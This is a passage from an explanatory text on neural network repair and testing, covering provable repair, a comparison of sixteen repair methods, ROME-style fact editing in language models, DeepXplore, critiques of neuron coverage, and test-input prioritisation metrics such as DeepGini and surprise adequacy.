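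On foggy digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better than provable repair on inputs outside the list. In under two seconds, it raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits by 60 points and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 3.2. The least damaging provable repair took 11 minutes, gained 43 points on foggy digits and lost 2.4 on clear ones. But fine-tuning with a different step size lost 31 points on clear digits, and in one test with fewer lines it ruined the network. Engineers need spare labelled data with either method, to detect such a failure after fine-tuning or to measure the effect of provable repair on inputs outside the list.

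The strongest evidence for provable repair comes from the third experiment, on a network with 13,350 weights that generates turning instructions to help aircraft avoid collisions. Sotoudeh and Thakur corrected violations of a safety rule on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional space of possible situations. The repaired network broke none of 5,466 previously correct test cases, while fine-tuning broke 650. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 similar violations outside the slices. The slices were two-dimensional because the calculation was too demanding in higher dimensions, so the proof doesn't cover most of the situations an aircraft could meet.

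Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, criticise repairs that change weights directly because even a small change to one layer can alter the network's answers to inputs very different from the one that failed. Their method, REASSURE, keeps all the original weights and adds a small patch network. The patch takes effect in the region around the failed input where the same neurons are active, and fades to zero just outside it.

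In Fu and Li's example, a network's output should stay between 0 and 2, but it is 2.6 for the input (0.9, 0.9). In the region around that input, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. REASSURE adds the patch −½x₁ − ½x₂ there, which lowers the output at that point to 1.7 and keeps the output within bounds throughout the region. Fu and Li prove that a patch always exists, that regions not touching the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs, and that no neighbouring region goes from correct to incorrect.

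These are strong assurances about side effects, but the patch's benefits are also confined to its region. Another person's barred seven will probably activate a different set of neurons and so lie in a different region, where the patch does nothing. Engineers could add a patch for every failure they found, but each one would enlarge the network without necessarily correcting the underlying fault, and the network would still misread other barred sevens.

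*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that guarantees correct behaviour on infinite sets of inputs without changing the network's structure, so engineers don't have to deploy the two-copy version. The guarantee still covers only the input sets that someone has specified.

### Sixteen methods on the same data

Most researchers who invent a repair method test it on networks and data they chose themselves. You et al. compared 16 methods under the same conditions, keeping the repair data separate from the test data and running each method three times. They used five image datasets: handwritten digits, faces, two versions of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each dataset had its own network, ranging from the small LeNet-5 to DenseNet121, which has 249 layers by the paper's count.

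They divided the methods into three groups. Six are model-level methods, which retrain or fine-tune the network, usually with selected or altered data. Eight are neuron-level methods, such as Arachne and NeuRecover, which search for the weights responsible for the errors. Two, including REASSURE, are layer-level methods, which work on particular layers or add to the network's structure.

| Group | Average repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
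|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model-level | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Neuron-level | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Layer-level | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

The repair rates are shares of the previously wrong inputs, although the paper's printed formula defines them differently. The negative flip rates are shares of all inputs, so the two columns need converting before they can be compared. For a network that gets 689 of 5,000 test pictures wrong, as the one for ordinary CIFAR-10 did, a model-level method with average rates would correct about 102 pictures and introduce 97 new errors. A neuron-level method would correct 50 and introduce 86, and a layer-level method would correct 41 and introduce 47. Changing fewer weights reduced new errors, but it reduced repairs by more.

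Even the better group, the model-level methods, often failed. They corrected more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy in only 10 of 25 combinations of method and dataset. The other two groups did so in 1 of 38. These counts exclude five model-level attempts that each reduced the network's accuracy by over 10%. Including them lowers the model-level success rate to a third, which is still far higher than the rate for the other groups.

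Methods within the same group produced very different results. HUDD, which groups failures by the network's internal activity and retrains on representative ones, raised accuracy by 5% on one version of CIFAR-10. In an example from You and colleagues, Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections do less damage, corrected 36.49% of errors but introduced new errors on 12.39% of inputs. Three methods never lowered accuracy on any dataset they could handle. One of them, GenMuNN, did so by changing so little that it corrected nothing on four of the five datasets.

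Some side effects don't appear in the accuracy figures. On the face pictures, the layer-level method 3M-DNN increased a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44%, while the neuron-level method INNER reduced it by 34%. On every dataset, HUDD made networks easier to fool with deliberately altered pictures, despite its good accuracy. No method was among the best on every measure.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to targeted repair because it measures corrections as a share of all the network's errors. Arachne works best on one kind of mistake, and a method that corrected every case of a stop sign being misread as a speed limit sign could still have a very low repair rate by this measure. The model-level results also don't show exactly what a company would get from routine retraining, since most of these methods add special ways of choosing data, altering it or adjusting weights.

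### Larger networks and running times

Repair became less effective as the networks grew. Apricot corrected over 70% of LeNet-5's errors on digits and raised its accuracy by 1.18%. On ResNet18, a larger network for the harder version of CIFAR-10, it corrected 2.62% of the errors and accuracy fell slightly. On DenseNet121 it did so much damage that You and colleagues did not count it as a repair. Methods that search for new weights, including Arachne, corrected at most 0.34% of DenseNet121's errors. Fine-tuning methods did better on that network without reducing accuracy.

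You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks. The pattern is clear, but the larger networks also had harder tasks, so task difficulty could also explain it. LeNet-5 started at 97.90% accuracy and ResNet18 at 65.54%. Separating the two effects would require testing several networks of different sizes on the same data. Either explanation suggests that current methods are less suited to a large network with a difficult task.

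Running times also varied more than the division into groups would suggest:

| Method | How it works | Handwritten digits | ImageNet |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| REASSURE | Adds a local patch | 13 s | Unsuitable |
| HUDD | Retrains on representative failures | 1 min 5 s | 12 h 6 min |
| Arachne | Searches for new values of a few weights | 1 min 12 s | 7 h 41 min |
| FSGMix | Fine-tunes on altered training pictures | 9 min 5 s | 25 h 32 min |
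| I-REPAIR | Trains only the most responsible weights | 17 min | 144 h 30 min |
| Apricot | Adjusts weights using extra trained copies | 13 h 46 min | Accuracy collapsed |

The two layer-level methods were the fastest where they worked, but neither worked on every dataset. REASSURE needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers, which many image networks lack. I-REPAIR changes only selected weights, but choosing them and testing candidate changes can take longer than training. On ImageNet, it took over five times as long as FSGMix, which fine-tunes on an enlarged set of training images.

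### Editing facts in a language model

All these results concern image classifiers. Language models are usually far larger, and their developers often want to correct something much narrower than a class of images. For example, a model might name a museum's former director when users ask who runs the museum. Retraining the whole model to change one name would be excessive. Model editing is a form of weight repair for such cases.

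ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes one matrix of weights in one layer. The layer multiplies this matrix, W, by a list of numbers k that represents the subject of the text, here the museum. The result, Wk, supplies information about the subject to later layers. ROME first finds a new result, v*, that would lead the model to give the new director's name. It then changes the matrix so that the museum's own list, k*, produces v*:

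W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) uᵀ / (u · k*)

Here u is a version of k*, adjusted to overlap as little as possible with the lists that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other subject k, the result changes by (v* − Wk*) times the ratio (u · k)/(u · k*). If that ratio is 0.05 for a neighbouring gallery, the gallery's result changes by a twentieth as much as the museum's. The same kind of overlap causes side effects in retraining.

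One edit may do no visible harm, but after hundreds, the small changes can add up, and a later edit can disturb an earlier one. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers. It can therefore account for overlaps among the new facts, but not for every other subject that people will ask about.

The formula guarantees only the output of one layer for one representation of the museum, and a differently worded question can produce a different representation. The edit also doesn't automatically update related facts, so a model edited to give the new director's name may still give the old one when asked who signs the museum's annual report.

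How well editing appears to work depends heavily on the test. In teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct beginning of the answer and checks whether the model predicts the next word. Suppose the new director's name has three words, and the model predicts each one correctly 90% of the time when the words before it are right. Its score on this test would be 90%. In ordinary use, the model has to produce the whole name itself, and it would succeed only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). It must also stop at the right place, which is not tested when the answer's length is fixed. In a realistic evaluation, the model writes its answer freely, and the tester rephrases the question and repeats the test after many other edits.

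Some faults, such as a tendency to write abusive replies, are too broad for editing because there is no single fact to replace. IRepair, a 2025 method unrelated to I-REPAIR, deals with such faults by continuing to train the model while changing only the layers most sensitive to the errors at each stage. It is a compromise between weight repair and fine-tuning, and engineers still have to supply examples of the behaviour they want.

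### When a targeted repair makes sense

The best reason to avoid ordinary retraining is a lack of the original training data. A company may have bought the network from a supplier, or the data may be private medical records that it had to delete. Engineers can still fine-tune on the failures they have collected, but *DeepPatch*, which proposes a way to repair image networks without the original data, warns that training only on corrupted pictures may greatly reduce accuracy on clean ones. Weight repair limits how much the network can change. Arachne still needs some inputs that the network handles correctly, but these can be new, and it needs far fewer of them than the original training set contained.

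The need for a guarantee can also be a reason to change the weights directly. For example, regulators may require a collision-avoidance network to obey a rule in certain exactly defined situations. Provable repair can guarantee that it does, as long as the network is small and someone can state the requirement mathematically. Retraining cannot guarantee this, however good the test results are.

Targeted repair is also worth considering when new errors create a lot of extra work. In safety-critical settings, people may have to investigate every failure and explain why it is acceptable, so each negative flip adds to their workload. Tokui and colleagues spoke with practitioners from more than ten companies, who agreed that being able to repair specific kinds of failure is important. A repair that fixes fewer errors but breaks only 40 inputs may then be preferable to one that fixes more but breaks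 400. Targeted repair can also serve as a stopgap for one dangerous mistake while engineers prepare the data for retraining.

Any of these repairs is more likely to work on a small network, but retraining a small network also takes little compute, which removes much of the repairs' advantage for the post office. Its engineers have the training data, LeNet-5 is quick to train, and the fault affects the handwriting of thousands of people. They would do better to collect more barred sevens and retrain.

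## Building a test suite that finds failures

The post office engineers have decided to retrain their network on barred sevens, but they have only a few dozen pictures from misdirected letters. They need many more, and they also want to find faults that nobody has complained about yet. For both, they have to build a test suite, and they can take its inputs from several sources.

### Where test inputs come from

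Held-out samples are the easiest to use because they already have labels, but they contain rare situations only as often as those situations occurred during data collection. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes two early accidents: a Google car hit a bus that it had predicted would give way, and a Tesla on autopilot hit a white trailer against a bright sky. Neither company's test set included such a case. A larger sample would include more rare cases, but labelling is slow. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 49,000 people spent about nine years labelling ImageNet.

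Inputs logged in real use include conditions that engineers did not foresee, but engineers mostly notice the failures that had visible consequences. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, point out that the system around a network can make up for a wrong prediction. If the network misreads one digit of a postcode but the sorting machine also reads the name of the town, the letter may still arrive and nobody reports a problem. Logs also record a failure only after it has happened to someone, which is a serious drawback for cars.

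In a simulator, engineers can stage a child running into the road thousands of times without danger. They place every object in the scene, so they can often calculate the right response. But they will miss any failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as an unusual reflection. Pei and colleagues also object that simulation is "completely unguided", because engineers choose the scenes without looking at what happens inside the network.

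Engineers can also transform inputs they already have, for instance by blurring a picture or adding rain to it. The old label usually still applies, and the test shows whether the network handles that particular change. But tilting a plain seven doesn't add a bar to it, so they could transform thousands of plain sevens and never discover that the network has trouble with barred ones.

Finally, a search program can generate inputs by altering a picture in small steps, using the network's outputs to choose each step, until the network fails. This finds failures quickly, including some that nobody would have thought to look for, but many of the resulting pictures are unlike any the network will receive in use.

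### When nobody knows the right answer

A test needs an expected output, and most new inputs come without one. Software testers call this the oracle problem. People can label a few hundred logged pictures, but not a million generated ones, and some inputs are hard even for experts to label. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it.

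Engineers can get around this problem by giving the same input to several networks built for the same task. If one network classifies an image as a 7 and another classifies it as a 2, at least one is wrong, and engineers can detect this without labeling the image. With three or more networks, they can use the majority's answer as a provisional label. This method, called differential testing, misses every mistake that all the networks share. For example, three networks trained on the same images of digits, very few of them barred sevens, may all classify a barred seven as a 2.

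Searching for disagreements between networks also works poorly when the networks are too alike. Pei and colleagues trained versions of LeNet-1, a small digit-reading network, on sets of different sizes and looked for inputs on which the versions disagreed. The search took 257 steps on average when the sets differed by 10,000 pictures and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by one picture, the search found no disagreements in 1,000 steps.

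Another approach, metamorphic testing, relies on properties that must survive a change. DeepTest, a 2018 tool for testing driving networks, is the best-known example. Rain does not alter the direction of a road, so adding rain to a picture should barely move the steering angle. A tester can write this as

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε

where f(x) is the angle the network chooses for picture x, T adds the rain and ε is the largest change the tester will accept. Suppose ε is 2 degrees. A network that steers 5 degrees left on the dry road and 4 degrees left in the rain passes. If it steers 6 degrees right in the rain, the angle has moved by 11 degrees and the network fails, although nobody has worked out the correct angle.

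*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) reports that DeepTest found more than 1,000 errors in driving networks using nine kinds of realistic transformation. One road picture can be altered in many ways, so there were probably far fewer underlying faults. A later tool, DeepRoad, used an image-generating network to add rain or snow to road scenes.

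A metamorphic test cannot detect a mistake that a network makes both before and after the tester changes the input. For example, if a test only checks that adding rain to an image doesn't change the steering angle, a network that steers towards a wall in both clear weather and rain will pass. The tester must also be right about how the change should affect the correct output. Light rain doesn't change the correct steering angle, but rotating the image may, and thick enough fog hides the road.

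### DeepXplore and the search for disagreement

Pei and colleagues combined differential testing with an idea from ordinary software testing. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during a set of tests, and a bug in a line that never runs will stay hidden. The measure is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code. In 15 networks, ten random inputs were enough to run all of the code, yet they never activated more than 34% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons:

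NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons n in the set N whose output out(n, x) exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test suite T.

Their tool, also called DeepXplore, starts from an unlabelled picture that all the networks classify the same way, say as a 7. It picks one network j at random, along with a neuron n that no test has activated yet. Then it changes the picture so as to increase

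Σ(k ≠ j) Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to the original class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of the chosen neuron. The total grows if the other networks stay confident of the 7, network j loses confidence in it and the neuron becomes more active. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ control the balance between these aims.

Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90 to the digit 7, the neuron's output is zero, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1. If the program picks the third network, the total is 0.95 + 0.93 − 0.90 = 0.98. After some changes to the picture, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.30 and the neuron's output is 0.6. The total is now 0.85 + 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.06 = 1.41, and the third network probably reads a different digit.

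To find these changes, the program uses the same calculus as training, but it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. It calculates how the total would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then alters the pixels to match. Users can restrict the changes to a uniform shift in brightness, to imitate lighting, or to small black patches, to imitate dirt on a lens. For Android malware, the program may add entries to an app's manifest file but not remove any, so that the app still works. Once the networks disagree, the program saves the picture and moves on to the next one.

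From 2,000 starting inputs, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, and on average each took less than a second to find on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on one picture but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it. The tool could also help trace a fault to mislabelled training data. Pei and colleagues labelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, trained a network on it, and generated pictures that this network classified as a 1 and a properly trained network classified as a 9. They then searched for the training pictures most similar to these and identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines.

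The contribution of neuron coverage is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran the search on digits three times with the coverage term and three times without it. Including the term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point, and the program found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. The generated pictures differed from their starting pictures by 7% to 30% more, which Pei and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. But this distance measures how much the program altered a picture, and a larger alteration does not necessarily reveal a different fault.

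Pei and colleagues also added 100 generated pictures, labelled by majority vote, to the 60,000 training pictures of three digit readers and trained them for five more passes. Average accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial pictures. These figures are leads over other additions to the training data, although the abstract describes them as an improvement of up to 3%. The paper lists the three networks at 98.3% to 99.0% accuracy on ordinary digits, so they could gain at most 1.7 points. A lead of 3 points is possible only if the other additions lowered accuracy, or if the comparison used less accurate versions of the networks or harder pictures.

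### Neuron coverage by hand

For example, a network with five neurons and a threshold of 0.5 might be tested on a suite of three pictures, two of plain digits and one of a barred seven. The network reads the plain digits correctly but misreads the barred seven as a 2.

| Neuron | Plain 7 | Plain 2 | Barred 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | **0.9** | 0.1 | **0.8** |
| B | 0.2 | **0.7** | **0.6** |
| C | **0.6** | 0.3 | **0.7** |
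| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.0 | **0.8** | 0.3 |

The plain 7 activates neurons A and C, so coverage is 2/5, or 40%. The plain 2 adds B and E, which brings it to 80%. The barred 7 activates A, B and C, which the first two pictures already covered, so coverage stays at 80%. A tester who kept only pictures that raised coverage would discard the one picture that reveals the fault.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25, the three pictures cover all five neurons, but at 0.75 they cover only A and E, or 40%. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, describe the choice of threshold as an open issue in early research on the measure.

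Pei and colleagues' printed formula counts a neuron only if it exceeds the threshold for all inputs. No neuron in the example does so, so coverage would be zero. Adding pictures to a suite could also never raise its coverage. In their experiments, Pei and colleagues instead count a neuron if it is active on at least one input, as the formula above does.

### The evidence against coverage

If coverage measures the quality of a test suite, suites with higher coverage should reveal more failures. Tools such as DeepXplore search for inputs that both cause errors and raise coverage, so the search for errors alone may account for the failures they find. An early short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), suggested that researchers had confused the effect of this search with the effect of coverage.

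Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this directly. They took two standard methods for altering pictures until a network fails, and added a term that raises coverage by spreading activity more evenly across the neurons. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 suites of 100 pictures each for eight networks that read digits, classified small photographs or steered cars. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and failures, one for each combination of network, method and four thresholds.

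Only two of the 64 correlations were both positive and strong, and 33 were negative. Those two, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same digit-reading network and the same attack method. With the other attack method, the correlations for that network at the same thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10.

The results show that a tester cannot use a suite's coverage to predict how many failures it will reveal. The abstract goes too far in concluding that higher coverage leads to fewer defects found, because most of the correlations were weak and their averages were mostly close to zero. The networks failed less often when the coverage term had more weight, on 35% of pictures at the highest setting compared with 65% without the term, but that may be because a search with two aims usually does less well on each.

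Raising coverage also skewed the suites toward certain outputs. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 pictures of each digit, all classified correctly by the network, and altered them to increase coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the pictures as an 8. Pictures of eights activate more neurons than pictures of most other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to push every picture toward being classified as an 8.

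In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether coverage helps after retraining. They trained 25 networks, then retrained each one three times, each time adding pictures from a different attack. Across all 100 networks, original and retrained, they found only a limited correlation between eight measures of coverage and robustness, meaning resistance to small, deliberate changes in the input.

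Yan and colleagues retrained eight networks in ten steps, each time adding the 250 generated pictures that raised coverage most to the training data. Coverage rose throughout, but robustness fluctuated without a steady trend, and most correlations between the two were below 0.4. In a separate test, they restricted an attack so that it could barely change coverage, and it still made the networks fail almost every time. Networks can evidently fail in this way without activating neurons that earlier tests had left inactive.

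The measure also rests on a disputed assumption. Pei and colleagues assumed that each neuron tends to detect its own feature. Harel-Canada and colleagues object that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, though Cammarata disputes this. Even if each neuron did detect a single feature, coverage would still ignore combinations. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single picture containing both would cover the two neurons, even if the suite never included a stop sign on an empty road. Five neurons that can each be on or off have 32 possible patterns, but one picture that activated all five would score 100%.

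More detailed measures have their own problems. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into equal sections and counts how many sections the suite reaches. Another, top-k coverage, counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. Feng and colleagues found that about 1% of a test set's inputs were enough to match the whole set's top-k coverage, so the measure could not distinguish the two. A related measure counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons. Yan and colleagues found that it mostly reflected the number of pictures, rising almost in proportion to that number whether the pictures were ordinary or built to cause errors.

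Critics of neuron coverage disagree about how well coverage works in ordinary software. Yan and colleagues consider the link between code coverage and software quality well established, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cite evidence that code coverage is not strongly correlated with a test suite's ability to find bugs. If Harel-Canada and colleagues are right, neuron coverage has the same weakness as code coverage, the measure it was based on.

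### Attempts to rescue coverage

Most of the critics' experiments used failures produced by attacks, which may differ from the errors a network makes on ordinary inputs. *NPC* (2022), which proposes a measure based on paths of neurons that lead to a decision, compared the two. In suites of 1,000 ordinary inputs, it replaced 1% to 10% of the inputs with ones the network got wrong. Neuron coverage rose with the number of natural errors, but not always with the number of adversarial ones.

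This is the best evidence that simple coverage carries some information about natural failures. It does not show that testers would find more of these failures by trying to increase coverage. Inputs that a network gets wrong are often unusual, and unusual inputs may activate rarely active neurons, but a search program can also activate those neurons by distorting a picture.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) largely accepts the criticism and proposes a replacement based on the distribution of outputs across a whole layer. In its tests on small photographs, ordinary test pictures scored higher on four older coverage measures than pictures from attacks that had succeeded more than 98% of the time. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews the replacement.

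Research on coverage has continued despite these doubts. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, survey 89 papers, starting with DeepXplore. They say the approach rests on the assumption that greater coverage makes errors more likely to surface. They also list the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing among the open challenges, so after eight years of work the field had still not settled whether its basic assumption holds.

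Engineers can still use coverage as a hint. If live inputs activate a group of neurons that no test input activates, those inputs are worth inspecting. But high coverage is little reason to trust a test suite or to train on its inputs.

### Invalid pictures and wrong labels

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest and found that the tools had turned many of the driving scenes completely white. These pictures kept their original steering angles, although nobody could choose an angle from a blank picture. DeepXplore's lighting rule may explain some of these cases. It lets the program brighten every pixel by the same amount, which erases the road if repeated enough times. The picture still passes the tool's check because each pixel has a permitted value.

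A picture can also remain clear but change its meaning. If a search program gradually erases the top stroke of a 7, people will eventually see a 1. A network that answers "1" is then right, but the suite still has the old label and records a failure. Testers who do not look at the pictures will overestimate how many failures they have found.

Such pictures do more damage once they enter the training data. Suppose the data include two blank road scenes, one labelled 10 degrees left and the other 10 degrees right. The network must output the same steering angle for both, and if training minimises the squared error, the best output is straight ahead. The network learns nothing about roads from these examples, but they still change weights it uses for real road scenes.

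Majority voting can even spread a fault. If two of three digit-recognition networks misread a barred 7 as a 2 and the third reads it correctly, the vote labels the picture as a 2. Retraining the third network on that label would push it towards the mistake it had avoided.

Yan and colleagues retrained networks on a mixture of original data and pictures generated by coverage-guided tools. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, on ordinary and generated pictures.

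| Task | Network | Ordinary pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | Three LeNets | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.1 to +2.4 |
| House numbers | Three small networks | +1.7 to +4.3 | +5.1 to +6.9 |
| Small photographs | ResNet-20 | −16.4 | +1.4 |
| Small photographs | VGG-16 | −82.8 | −47.4 |

On house numbers, retraining helped with both kinds of picture. On handwritten digits, it barely changed ordinary accuracy, which casts further doubt on the gain that Pei and colleagues reported for the same family of networks. After retraining, VGG-16 had 10% accuracy on ten classes, no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues say that very large distortions in the generated photographs made it hard for training to settle on good weights. Different training settings might have avoided the collapse, so the distortions may not be the whole cause.

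Some tools discard a picture if any pixel has changed by more than a set amount. Yan and colleagues point out that this test is crude, because shifting a picture slightly to one side changes many pixels a lot without changing the picture's meaning. A limit loose enough to allow such shifts will also allow some pictures that nobody can read.

People therefore still need to look at some of the pictures. The post office engineers could collect barred sevens from the logs, make several versions of each by tilting the digit and thickening the strokes, and ask postal workers to read a random sample of 100. If the workers misread or cannot read eight of them, about 8% of the batch is probably unusable. The engineers should then reduce the tilt and thickness and generate a new batch before training.

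## Choosing which failures to train on

The post office engineers can label only a small share of their logged pictures, even though anyone can read a digit at a glance. Labeling takes much longer for the hospital model in *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026), which predicts which intensive-care patients will be readmitted. A doctor needs 10 to 15 minutes to check one prediction, so checking 200 would take 33 to 50 hours.

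Only the few highest-ranked inputs can be labelled, so the selection metric determines which failures the network can learn from. Many metrics rank the inputs most likely to be mispredicted first. This is sensible for finding failures, but the experiments below show that it is often a poor way to choose training data.

### Scores based on uncertainty

The simplest metrics use only the probabilities that the network gives to each class. DeepGini, introduced by Feng and colleagues, is one minus the sum of their squares:

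DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random, using the network's probabilities, would differ. It is zero when the network is certain and highest when all the classes are equally probable. Suppose a network that sorts pictures into three classes gives one picture the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. That picture's score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. A picture with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.185, so the first picture ranks higher.

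Entropy, an older measure from information theory, is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Two simpler scores are 1 minus the highest probability and 1 minus the gap between the two highest probabilities.

| Score | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepGini | 0.62 | 0.185 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 1.03 | 0.39 |
| One minus the highest probability | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One minus the gap between the top two | 0.80 | 0.15 |

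All four scores put the first picture ahead of the second, but they can disagree on other pictures. A picture with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the highest possible gap score, 1, but its DeepGini score is 0.5, lower than the first picture's 0.62. With just two classes, the four scores always produce the same ranking, because each one rises as the higher probability falls towards 0.5. This agreement is useful for judging how much of a retraining result is due to chance.

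Ranking inputs by uncertainty misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. If LeNet-5 reads a barred seven as a 2 with a probability of 0.97, the image will be near the bottom of the list. A network trained on very few barred sevens has had little chance to learn to assign them lower confidence.

### Surprise, diversity and clusters

Distance-based surprise adequacy, or DSA, compares the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data. Let a(x) be the list of outputs from the neurons in a chosen layer. DSA first finds x₁, the training example with the most similar activity among those in the class that the network has predicted. It then finds x₂, the example from any other class that is most similar to x₁, and divides one distance by the other:

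DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(x₁)‖ / ‖a(x₁) − a(x₂)‖

Suppose the network reads a barred seven as a 2. The nearest 2 in the training data is 6 units away, and that 2 is 4 units from the nearest example of another digit, so DSA is 1.5. For an ordinary 2, the distances might be 1 and 5, which gives 0.2. The barred seven ranks higher even if the network was confident about it. DSA is slow because it requires many comparisons with the training data. In tests by Weiss and Tonella, ranking a set of handwritten digits took about 18 minutes with DSA and about a second with DeepGini. A related metric, likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA), estimates how rare the network's activity on an input is compared with its activity on the training data.

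Diversity metrics score a whole set of inputs instead of each input separately. Geometric diversity (GD) uses another, already trained network to compute a list of features for each picture, then measures the volume that the lists span. A near copy of a picture already in the set adds almost nothing to the volume. A second metric, STD, uses the standard deviation of the features. Neither metric uses the outputs of the network under test.

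Clustering metrics group similar inputs. PACE, for example, then selects representatives from each group, so a common kind of input cannot take up the whole labelling budget. Coverage metrics select inputs that activate more neurons or, in the case of k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), more sections of each neuron's range. Random selection doesn't use the network, so it takes almost no computation, and it selects each kind of input about as often as it occurs.

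### DeepGini and its replication

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on eight combinations of network and image dataset. The networks were already too accurate on ordinary pictures to show a clear improvement, so the retraining experiment used adversarial pictures, which an algorithm had altered to cause errors. They split these into two halves and ranked one half with each metric. For each ranking, they added the top 10% to the training data and trained a new network. They then tested it on the other half, all of which the original network had misclassified. Average accuracy was 96% with DeepGini and 83% to 85% with the coverage and surprise-coverage metrics.

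This was a large advantage, but the comparison did not include retraining on randomly chosen pictures, so we can't tell whether DeepGini was good or the coverage metrics were worse than random selection. The adversarial pictures also favoured DeepGini, as Weiss and Tonella point out. Most attacks alter a picture just enough to make the network choose a wrong class, which leaves the other classes with fairly high probabilities. DeepGini gives such pictures high scores, but errors that arise naturally need not have this pattern.

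In 2022, Weiss and Tonella repeated the experiments with their own code. They compared 39 approaches: DeepGini, 24 versions of neuron coverage, ten surprise metrics and four other uncertainty scores. Because chance differences in training can change the results, they trained 100 networks for each of four tasks. The tasks were classifying handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and film reviews. They used corrupted inputs, such as blurred pictures and reviews with typing errors, instead of adversarial ones.

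To compare rankings, they used the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. The name is misleading in the terms used here, because it counts mispredictions. For n inputs with k mispredictions at positions o₁ to oₖ in the ranking,

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

If a model mispredicts two of ten inputs and a metric ranks those two first and third, APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If the metric ranks them ninth and tenth, APFD is 0.10. Random order gives 0.5 on average.

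DeepGini scored well on this measure, from 69% to 98%. Most coverage metrics were little or no better than random order. One version of neuron coverage scored only 27% on ordinary film reviews, which means it tended to put mispredictions towards the end of the ranking. But DeepGini was no better than the simple scores, and the differences between it, entropy and one minus the highest probability were not statistically significant.

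The retraining results were much closer together. The researchers split each test set in two, used the metrics to select inputs from one part, and measured accuracy on the other. They also retrained networks on randomly selected inputs. The table shows accuracy on the sets that included corrupted inputs.

| Task | Before retraining | Random | DeepGini | DSA | KMNC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
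| Handwritten digits | 93.68% | 95.52% | 96.41% | 96.32% | 93.65% |
| Clothing | 72.17% | 75.20% | 76.50% | 76.61% | 73.24% |
| Small photographs | 64.74% | 65.66% | 66.23% | 66.04% | 65.64% |
| Film reviews | 80.28% | 81.45% | 81.82% | 81.93% | 81.43% |

Most of the benefit came from adding new labelled inputs of any kind. Random selection alone produced 62% to 76% of DeepGini's improvement. DeepGini's lead over random selection was at most 1.30 points here and 0.17 points on ordinary data. Digit images selected by KMNC were useless for retraining, although the same number of random images raised accuracy by almost two points.

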